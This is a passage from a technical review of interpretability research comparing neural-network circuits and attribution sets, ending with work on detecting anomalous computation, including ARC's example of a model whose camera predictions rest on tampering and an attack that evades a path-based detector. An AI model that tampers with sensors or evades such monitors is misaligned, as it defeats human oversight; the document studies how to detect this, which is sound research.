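| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
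| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| What to calculate first | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

The two arithmetic circuits were almost interchangeable, although their prompts use different tokens. Neither affected verb agreement. This is good evidence that the circuits depend more on the task than on the vocabulary.

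Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small set of edges may perform much of the computation for several tasks. If so, counting shared edges would understate their importance. They conclude that low overlap "does not necessarily imply strong mechanistic independence", but still interpret their results as evidence of a broad separation between arithmetic and language. Both conclusions are reasonable because the evidence for separation includes low transfer as well as low overlap.

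The transfer scores also call for some caution. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on arithmetic, which seems high given that spelling involves no calculation. When the researchers used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 instead of a fixed 2.5% of edges, transfer from the spelling circuits fell, probably because the larger circuits, those with 2.5% of edges, had included some that spelling didn't need.

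The verb agreement circuit's score of 0.31 on choosing what to calculate first is also suspicious, because the test measured only the first token of the answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". The score fell when the researchers scored whole answers, so much of the apparent transfer probably came from an easy test.

### Is equal performance enough?

Two circuits can score equally well without computing the same thing, just as a pupil who memorises a multiplication table and one who adds repeatedly can both get every answer right. Accuracy is an especially coarse measure because it counts only whether the top prediction is correct.

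The copying experiment compared circuits on individual prompts. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases, and circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band. This is good evidence that frequency doesn't explain their disagreements. It is not strong evidence that the circuits compute the same thing, because the agreement is about what accuracy alone would produce. Average accuracy in these models was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time.

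The same study found a difference between rare and common words that the transfer test didn't detect. It read the models' predictions at intermediate layers and recorded when they settled on the final answer. For rare words, this happened 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The full models also showed this difference, so the search for circuits didn't create it. Its cause is unknown. The models may do the same computation more slowly for rare words, or some later components may do extra work on them.

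A successful transfer test shows that the differences between two circuits don't matter much for the measured behaviour. This is stronger evidence of a shared computation if the test covers whole answers, individual inputs and intermediate activations, and if the circuits are small. A failed transfer test is usually better evidence of a difference than low overlap is, as long as circuits from repeated searches transfer to each other.

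### Transfer tests for a hidden neuron

These experiments all explain a network's output. The equivalent test for a hidden neuron is to find its attribution set on one group of inputs, ablate all upstream components outside that set on another group, and measure the neuron's activation.

The running example, in which the target's activation is 2.5 on both A and B, shows what this can add. Setting everything outside each input's attribution set to zero gives the following:

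| Attribution set | Activation on A | Activation on B |
|---|---|---|
| From A: {$u_1$, $u_2$} | 3 | 2.5 |
| From B: {$u_2$} | 0 | 2.5 |

A's set works on B, but B's set doesn't work on A, because $u_2$ alone can't overcome the bias on A. The test shows that A depends on something B doesn't need, which a single similarity number can't capture.

Low overlap means something somewhat different for a neuron's immediate inputs than for a circuit. A circuit search can involve arbitrary choices between redundant edges. Measuring direct contributions requires no such choice, so a difference between them is a real difference in what supplied the activation. Arbitrary choices enter when researchers apply a threshold or trace further back. A real difference may still not matter for the computation if the two sources carry the same information.

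Swapping activations between inputs can help test this, but not if the swap replaces the whole residual stream that a neuron reads. That stream completely determines the neuron's activation, so the swap would always reproduce the activation from the other input. A more useful experiment would replace only the outputs of certain heads or neurons, or make the swap several layers earlier, so that the layers in between still have to compute the neuron's input.

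Measuring a neuron's activation is stricter than measuring accuracy in one way, because the attribution set has to reproduce a particular value and not just the right top answer. But a single number carries much less information than a model's full set of predictions, and unrelated inputs can easily produce the same number. The test therefore needs many inputs with different activations, including some on which the neuron should stay inactive. An attribution set that reproduces the activation on all of them is much better evidence of a shared computation than one that works on a single pair.

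## Experiments in which shared components do different work

Upstream components can have identical attribution scores on two inputs even though the network computes the target neuron's activation differently. The scores measure how much each component contributed, but not how the contributions combined or what information they carried.

### A product and a sum with the same scores

Suppose a target neuron's activation depends on two upstream neurons and a switch $s$, which is either 0 or 1:

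$$t = s\,u_1 u_2 + (1 - s)(u_1 + u_2)$$

The target multiplies $u_1$ and $u_2$ when $s = 1$ and adds them when $s = 0$. If both are 2, the activation is 4 either way.

RelP holds gates constant and halves the gradient through each factor of a product. With the switch treated as a gate, the derivative with respect to $u_1$ is 1 for both the product (2/2) and the sum. Each neuron therefore scores 2 in both cases, so the Jaccard and cosine similarities are both 1.

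| At $u_1 = u_2 = 2$, with $s$ fixed | $s = 1$ (product) | $s = 0$ (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Scores with halved gradients | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Activation after doubling $u_1$ | 8 | 6 |
| Activation after doubling both | 16 | 8 |
| Activation after setting $u_1$ to 0 | 0 | 2 |

Interventions easily distinguish the two cases. Gradient times activation also gives them different scores, but only because its scores for the product add up to twice the activation. Halving the gradients corrects this total, and the scores then no longer distinguish the cases.

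Scoring the switch wouldn't help on this input, because the switch determines which computation the neuron performs but doesn't affect the result. The derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ is $u_1 u_2 - (u_1 + u_2)$, which is 0 here, and flipping the switch leaves the activation at 4.

Other inputs can reveal the difference. If $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = 1$, the halved scores are 1.5 and 1.5 for the product and 3 and 1 for the sum. The cosine similarity falls to 0.89, but at a threshold of 20% of the total, both attribution sets still contain both neurons. Making the same change to both inputs and comparing the target's responses is more informative.

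### A relay that carries two kinds of information

Shared components can also be misleading if the trace stops too early. Suppose a target $t = 2r$ has one immediate source, a relay neuron $r = v_1 + v_2$. On input C, $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 0$. On input D, $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 2$.

| Traced back to | Scores on C | Scores on D | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer back: $r$ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
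| Two layers back: $v_1$, $v_2$ | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 |

No fixed attribution depth is right in every case. If $v_1$ detects dogs and $v_2$ detects mazes, the relay is polysemantic, and the perfect overlap one layer back is misleading. But if $v_1$ detects French words and $v_2$ detects French accents, the relay signals French on both inputs, and the complete lack of overlap two layers back exaggerates the difference.

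Patching the relay's value from C into D can't show whether the relay computes something different on each, because its value is 2 on both. Ablating $v_1$ shows that only C depends on $v_1$. To decide whether this amounts to a different computation, we would also need to know what $v_1$ and $v_2$ represent.

### High overlap with a reference circuit

A circuit can contain almost all the right components and still fail. If a computation is a chain of ten steps, a circuit that includes nine of them has 90% of the components but may not carry any signal from the first step to the last.

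In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues compared automatically discovered circuits for GPT-2 Small with circuits that earlier studies had worked out by hand. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the manual circuit for the John-and-Mary task had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a year with a later one, had a faithfulness of 51%.

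One reason for caution is that the manual John-and-Mary circuit leaves out MLP layers, so an automatic circuit could match its attention heads closely while lacking connections through MLPs that those heads depend on. The manual circuit may itself be incomplete, which is also a reason not to rely on overlap with it.

The subject–verb agreement experiment compared EAP's and EAP-IG's circuits with circuits built from real patching scores. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, yet only EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness. This is likely because EAP's circuit lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. The circuit can't work without that edge, but leaving out one edge barely lowers the overlap.

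Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across nine tasks, using the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful for each task. Overlap was more useful here, with a correlation with cross-task faithfulness of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Some of this correlation comes from the easy cases, because circuits that share almost nothing usually fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits usually succeed.

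At moderate overlap, the results varied much more:

| Pair of tasks | Node overlap (Jaccard) | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a category, and naming a capital's country | 0.58 | 0.61 in one direction, 0.2 in the other |
| Greater-Than with prices, and Greater-Than with sequences | 0.64 | high in both directions |

The circuit for naming a category worked fairly well on capitals, but the capitals circuit did not work well on category naming. Jaccard similarity can't predict this difference, so Hanna and colleagues also tried directed containment, the fraction of one circuit that appears in the other. The category circuit was much larger than the others, and directed containment captured how broadly it worked across tasks. But the measure overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Greater-Than and naming a category.

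### A single circuit for two tasks

These comparisons assume that each task's circuit represents one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens if this assumption is false. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to four tasks:

- the John-and-Mary task
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
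- entity binding, where a prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one box
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence

They built circuits from the top 5% of edges, ranked by average score over a dataset. They measured faithfulness as the difference between the model's output logits for the right answer and a wrong one.

They first found circuits for two tasks separately, then found another circuit from a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama, with EAP-IG scores:

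| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, while the mixed circuit worked on both. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit might have concluded that Llama handles addition and entity binding in the same way.

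The edges of the mixed circuit suggest instead that it combines two mechanisms. Of these edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Results were similar for the other task pairs, models and attribution methods, with 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges appearing in at least one of the separate circuits.

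All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%), yet it is just as faithful on addition. The other 57% must be either unnecessary for addition or replaceable by edges in the mixed circuit.

The same thing could happen with a hidden neuron. If a researcher averages a neuron's attributions over every input that activates it, the result may combine the components that activate it on images of dogs with those that activate it on images of mazes. Ablating everything outside this combined set could leave the neuron's activation intact on both kinds of image, even if separate components cause the activation on each kind.

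### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can involve several mechanisms. They made 32 variants of the four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts. For example, they varied the number of people in the John-and-Mary task and replaced names with single letters. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it.

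If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits for variants $i$ and $j$, and $F_j$ is faithfulness on variant $j$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = F_j(C_j) - F_j(C_i)$$

Transfer from $i$ to $j$ counts as a failure if this loss exceeds the random variation in faithfulness, estimated by resampling the test prompts. The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across the three models.

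| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median Jaccard similarity of edges | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The typical overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways and pairs that transferred only one way. It was lower for pairs that failed in both directions, but there were only seven such pairs. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore not help much in deciding which group a new pair belonged to.

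Even the median similarity of 0.45 is high in absolute terms. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share 62% of their edges, while two random circuits, each with 5% of the edges, would have a similarity of about 0.03. Part of the overlap may come from shared hubs, which wouldn't be enough to make the circuits interchangeable.

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. In one comparison in Llama, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. We would expect this if adding three numbers requires everything needed to add two, plus something more.

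The counts of failures also need caution, because a small loss counts the same as a complete breakdown if both exceed the random variation. Resampling test prompts doesn't show how much circuits differ when researchers repeat the search on new prompts of the same variant. That comparison matters because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits often did much the same work. Still, some losses were too large to dismiss. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list was 0.93 faithful on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

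In that series of variants, transfer was stronger between circuits that overlapped more. Circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions, and transfer also weakened with distance. Overlap may be a better guide when only one property of the input changes, because the overlap between neighbouring inputs provides a baseline. The medians in the table combine several tasks and models, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding.

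### Clustering examples by their edge scores

If a dataset mixes several mechanisms, it would help to separate the examples before averaging their scores. Rai and colleagues tried to do this without using the task labels:

1. Compute the attribution score of every edge on each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
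3. Reduce each list, which has about a million entries for Llama, to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Group the examples with k-means.
5. Find a separate circuit for each group.

Rai and colleagues clustered examples by the causes of the model's output, whereas PURE clusters them by the causes of one hidden neuron's activation. As a control, Rai and colleagues also divided the examples into the same number of groups at random.

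The method separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixed datasets. In GPT-2, it produced four clusters of John-and-Mary examples and three of sequence-completion examples. Each cluster's circuit worked well on its own task and poorly on the other. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks, as expected, because every random group contained examples of both.

Within a single task, the method worked best on the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction. All the John-and-Mary examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% expected from random assignment. But the circuits from these clusters clearly divided the variants in only four of the seven cases and weakly in a fifth. Random groups produced a division in two of the seven. On the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently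 better than random groups.

Rai and colleagues treat each cluster as a hypothesis that its examples use a similar mechanism, partly because the method relies on attribution scores to reflect what the model does. The clusters also depend on choices such as the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. For pairs of variants of the same task, the automatic criterion split the data too finely, so the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which someone without labels would not know.

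A result from GPT-2 shows why a further test is needed. Two clusters consisted of John-and-Mary examples with letters instead of names. The circuit for one cluster was most faithful on such examples, but the circuit for the other wasn't. Looking only at the examples in the second cluster would have suggested a specialised mechanism that its circuit didn't support.

In the switch example, the product and the sum have the same scores at $u_1 = u_2 = 2$, so no clustering of those scores could separate them. Marking edges as 1 or 0 makes such failures more likely, because it also discards differences in size and sign.

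### The same attention head with different signals

An attention head writes a vector to later layers, whereas a neuron sends a single number, so a head can appear in two circuits while receiving or passing on quite different information. To detect such differences, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced the signals between components as well as the components themselves.

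Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends from one token to another. Before normalisation across positions, the score that determines attention from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$x_t^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k (x_t^\top p_k)(q_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix of fixed weights. The right-hand side comes from the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits it into pairs of directions $p_k$ and $q_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each pair acts like a channel: attention increases when one token has a strong component along $p_k$ and the other has a matching component along $q_k$.

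A signal is what one upstream component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals. ACC++ can therefore trace what determines attention weights, which RelP holds constant.

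Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts for the John-and-Mary task, in 15 wordings. Half name the recipient first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"), and half name the giver first ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). The researchers traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly and clustered the circuits by Jaccard similarity.

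In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B they didn't divide cleanly by either. Comparing edges instead of nodes made the groups clearer, and comparing edges together with their signals made them clearer still. A list of components therefore doesn't show some of the differences between prompts.

The clearest example is head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2, known as a name mover because it attends to the right name and copies it to the output. It appears in the circuits for both orders. Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each group and compared the signals that the head received. The cosine similarity was negative for the signals at the final "to" and near zero for those at the name the head attended to.

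The researchers used a language model to describe the signals. When the giver comes first, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final "to". The name mover then attends to "Kelly". This wouldn't work when the recipient comes first, so the name mover relies instead on more general cues about parallel phrases and repeated elements. It performs the same final step in both cases, but the model uses different signals to find the right name.

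Head 9 in layer 5, by contrast, received almost the same signals for both orders. Head 2 in layer 3 in one circuit and head 7 in layer 4 in the other also received nearly the same signals as each other at the final position of their attention links. A comparison of components would count the name mover as shared and these last two heads as different, but a comparison of signals should give something closer to the opposite result.

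The evidence about the name mover comes from one typical prompt per group, and those prompts differ in wording and names. The clean split by name order across the whole dataset makes wording a less likely explanation, at least in GPT-2. The descriptions of the signals are less certain. Only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. ACC++ stops at MLP layers, so it can't show why an MLP produced a signal.

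A similar pattern appears across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLP layers for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its signals grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for genetic distance, though four languages provide only six pairs. Comparing signals shows both how the languages differ and what they have in common, while comparing only components would miss the differences.

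The attribution score from a head to a hidden neuron reduces the head's output vector to one number. The same head could have a score of 2 on two prompts but attend to the right name for a different reason on each. To detect this difference, we would need to trace the signals that directed the head's attention.

### When high overlap does reflect shared work

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides a more favorable case. It compares the John-and-Mary task with Colored Objects, in which GPT2-Medium is given a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must output the pencil's color. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

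Path patching identified 25 attention heads in GPT2-Medium that were important for both the John-and-Mary task and the Colored Objects task. Four others were important only for the John-and-Mary task and three only for the Colored Objects task, so the two circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads on average.

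The heads also seemed to have similar roles. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy the answer. The main difference lies between these steps:

| Step | John-and-Mary | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | the giver's name | the object in the question |
| Direct the mover heads | inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | content gatherer heads tell them which object to look for |
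| Copy the answer | the other name | the object's color |

Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherer heads by blocking their attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, which is close to guessing among three colors. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

They then intervened on the heads that were missing from the Colored Objects circuit. The three inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colors instead of only the wrong ones. Replacing their activations with those from another prompt slightly improved the model's performance. A method that counted active components would therefore have overestimated the shared work, because these heads were active on both tasks but useful on only one.

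To test whether the missing step could still work, Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to split their attention between the two wrong colors. They did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

| Intervention | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

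The higher accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Forcing a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colors should raise accuracy on almost any such task, since it directly lowers those colors' logits.

The mover heads' response to the intervention is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap. Their attention to the wrong colors fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while their attention to the right color stayed high or increased. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The John-and-Mary circuit predicts this response, because its inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the words that the inhibition heads attend to. The intervention therefore showed that the connection between these heads works the same way on a very different prompt, which the overlap could not have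 shown.

However, the experiment didn't show that the model normally uses this connection on Colored Objects. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads gave the mover heads a noisy signal. The experiment supports the view that the mover heads can respond to inhibition on both tasks, and that both tasks use the same steps for detecting repetitions and copying, but the model directs the copying differently on each task.

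Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so the result doesn't show how common such reuse is. They examined two less similar tasks for comparison. For Greater-Than, only 3 of 18 components also appeared in the John-and-Mary circuit, and 4 of 18 appeared in the Colored Objects circuit. For naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 components appeared in both main circuits.

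The four shared components for capitals were all mover heads. They extracted the capital from the model's representation of the country, which early MLP layers had built up. As in the relay example, the last step uses some of the same components, but they receive their information from a different source.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) faces a similar problem. It selected attention heads using symbolic prompts, then tested them on prompts in ordinary language. The heads had some effect on both, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the paper notes that the heads' common role might be limited to processing the answer and might not include combining evidence. It also cites work in which the John-and-Mary circuit kept working on altered prompts but gained extra input connections, and warns against assuming that a circuit will either be reused or fail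 in a new setting.

The overlap between two tasks' most important heads may also depend on model size. Merullo and colleagues briefly compared the ten most important heads for the John-and-Mary and Colored Objects tasks in larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Yet at least five of the top ten John-and-Mary heads in GPT2-XL had the same role on Colored Objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, despite not being in the top ten for that task. A larger model may have more heads that can do each job, so two tasks can have different top-ten heads but still use a similar general method.

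## Using attributions to detect unusual computation

If attributions show which computation a network ran, they should help to flag inputs that the network processes abnormally. Researchers can test this on inputs they know to be abnormal, such as images altered to fool a classifier, or questions that trigger a behaviour they trained into a language model. Detecting an unusual computation should be easier than explaining it, because detection only requires finding a difference.

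Most of the results below are AUC scores. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Comparing an image's path with its class

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, try to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a network misclassify them. For a target neuron with value $n$ before its nonlinearity, they find the smallest set $K$ of inputs that supplies at least a fraction $\theta$ of that value:

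$$\min_K |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{k \in K} w_k a_k \ge \theta n$$

The method begins with the output neuron for the predicted class. Each neuron it keeps becomes a target in turn, until the method reaches the first layer. The neurons and connections it keeps make up the image's effective path.

In the running example, the target's value is 2.5 on both A and B, so with $\theta = 0.5$ the set has to supply 1.25. $u_1$ alone is enough on A and $u_2$ alone is enough on B, so the two paths don't overlap at this step. The rule takes the largest contributions first, so it leaves out $u_3$ and anything else that lowered a neuron's value.

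Qiu and colleagues merge the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class into one class path. In LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the class paths of different digits had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of about 0.5. The similarity was 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, and about 0.35 on average between 1 and the other digits.

To check a new image, they measure how much of its path lies within the path of its predicted class. If $S$ holds the image's connections and $S_c$ those of the class, the score is

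$$\frac{|S \cap S_c|}{|S|}$$

In LeNet, almost all normal test images scored 1 and most adversarial images scored lower. For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues computed a score for each layer, did the same for a second path traced from the network's second-choice class, and combined the scores in a linear model. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet and 0.82 to 0.89 for AlexNet and ResNet-50 when the attacker didn't aim for a particular wrong class. The linear model had to be trained on some adversarial images, but it also worked on types of attack it hadn't been trained on.

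Tracing one image through all of ResNet-50 took 68 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for only the last few layers. In AlexNet, tracing back further than the last three layers did not improve the AUC for almost any attack, so most of the information the detector uses is available close to the output.

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, designed hardware and cheaper selection rules to make this fast enough to run alongside the classifier. These are the running times with detection, relative to running the network alone:

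| How Ptolemy selects neurons | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, until contributions reach half of the target's value | 12.3× | 195.4× |
| Backwards, every contribution above a fixed threshold | 1.2× | 3.2× |
| Forwards, every activation above a fixed threshold | 1.02× | 2.1× |

With the first rule, the AUC on AlexNet was 0.86 at $\theta = 0.1$, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9. Gan and colleagues say it fell at 0.9 because the class paths were larger, so they overlapped more and were harder to tell apart.

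The forward rule is the most informative for our purposes because it isn't an attribution method. It picks neurons with high activations, regardless of what they contributed to. Yet its AUC was only 0.03 below that of effective paths on AlexNet, and at most 0.01 below on ResNet18.

Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector by altering images until the network's activations resembled those for a normal image from the target class. Detection got worse as the attack matched more layers, but it still worked. This is encouraging, although they had to match activations because the path itself has no useful gradient to optimise. An attacker who found a way to match paths directly might do better.

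### A different computation, or different activations?

*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves even further from attribution. It defines a path as one neuron from each layer. The search starts with a random path and swaps one neuron at a time, keeping the swap if the activations along the new path help to detect more of a set of known abnormal images. The detector then combines votes from 21 such paths. The procedure doesn't require one neuron on a path to have contributed to the next, so the paths are small samples of activations that are useful for detection.

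The method had the highest AUC in nearly all the tests that Zhao and colleagues ran against other path methods, and it also detects random noise and images from unrelated datasets. But its performance partly depends on having examples of the attack it needs to detect. On a ResNet trained on small photographs, its AUC for one attack was 0.976 when the search used examples of all five attacks, and 0.849 when it used examples of only one other attack.

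Zhao and colleagues also tested effective paths with both the original overlap score and the activations of neurons sampled from the same paths. Across four of their five combinations of network and dataset, the activations gave the higher AUC in 12 of 20 cases. The largest gap was 0.998 against 0.729. When overlap gave the higher AUC, the margin was usually small. The two versions also used different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the paths, but it gives no reason to think that overlap captures something that activations miss.

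A simpler explanation for the unusual paths of adversarial images is that the images contain features of two classes. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the network calls it a dog. The image still looks like a cat, so it probably still activates many neurons that respond to cats, and its path will include connections that are rare for dogs. Qiu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they traced the second-choice class. Adversarial images matched that class's path better than normal images did, which the researchers attribute to the second choice often being the image's true class. The detector may therefore be responding to a mixture of cat and dog content that the network processes in its usual way. Ordinary photographs of a cat and a dog together would be a good control. If the detector flagged those too, it would be responding to unusual content rather than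 unusual computation.

### Was it for the normal reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has tried to define the problem in a way that avoids this confusion. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", means getting a model to report what it knows.) When the model predicts that a diamond will stay on camera, the reason is usually that the diamond will stay in the vault, but it might be that a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so we would like to know whether the model made its prediction for the normal reason.

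In ARC's formulation, $f(x)$ is some number that the model computes and $D$ is a set of normal inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. An odd input can pass this test if the model handles it normally, and an ordinary one can fail. The definition also works for a hidden neuron, with its activation as $f$.

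ARC proposes to find an explanation of the behaviour on $D$ that consists of many parts, then look for parts that aren't needed to explain the behaviour on normal inputs. The detector flags $x^*$ if some subset of the explanation accounts for nearly all of the behaviour on $D$ but not for the behaviour on $x^*$.

A simplified version for our target neuron shows how this differs from comparing attribution sets. Suppose all the normal inputs resemble A, and a subset must reproduce at least 99% of the activation on A. Without $u_2$, the activation on A is at most 2 instead of 2.5, so every acceptable subset includes $u_2$. Since $u_2$ is enough to reproduce the activation on B, B counts as normal, even though its effective path doesn't overlap with A's. If $u_2$ supplied only 0.5% of the activation on normal inputs, an acceptable subset could exclude it, and the test would flag B.

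This seems like a better question than whether two sets are similar, because it allows a new input to use any part of the usual mechanism in a different proportion. It can still raise false alarms. ARC gives the example of a model whose training included no robberies. If a clever defence stops a thief, the diamond stays on camera because it is safe, but the detector may still flag this as it would tampering, because the reason is new. A detector for hidden neurons would have the same problem with any legitimate cause missing from the normal inputs.

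### One explanation for normal and abnormal cases

Commenting on Paul Christiano's Alignment Forum post about ARC's proposal, Ramana Kumar objected that the same mechanistic explanation might cover both normal and abnormal cases. The explanation refers to the network's weights and activations, not to diamonds. Suppose the network tracks objects with a group of neurons that works properly on every training input. On a new input, the same neurons might wrongly identify a fake diamond as the original. An explanation based on those neurons would still hold, even though the real diamond was gone.

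paulfchristiano (2022) replied that it doesn't matter if one explanation covers both cases, as long as another one covers the training inputs and fails on the new input. He couldn't think of a concrete case in which no such explanation exists, and asked for examples.

Christiano's reply depends on dividing the explanation finely enough. In the earlier relay example, no subset of the target's immediate sources explains C but not D, because both need the relay. Tracing back one more layer separates C and D. Real attribution sets often consist of whole attention heads or MLP layers, so Kumar's objection is a practical problem even if Christiano is right in principle.

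### Carmichael numbers

There may also be cases where no efficient method can tell two mechanisms apart, however finely it divides the network. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and passes $n$ if

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ leaves a remainder of $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, and most other numbers quickly fail. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime but pass for every $a$.

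The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because it has no repeated prime factors and because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself. The test uses the same steps for both kinds of number, and none of those steps involves finding factors.

Someone who knew only Fermat's test might take "passes the test" to mean "is prime". If they searched for a number that passes and has some other property that is rare among primes, they could easily end up with a Carmichael number. ARC worries that an AI system searching for plans that look good on camera could similarly end up with a plan that involves tampering.

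Better tests can tell the two apart. For $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, the number $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67, and $67^2$ leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 isn't prime. A computer that calculates $2^{560}$ by repeated squaring also calculates $2^{140}$, so the evidence is among its intermediate values. But you have to know what to look for, and mathematicians went a long time without an efficient test of this kind.

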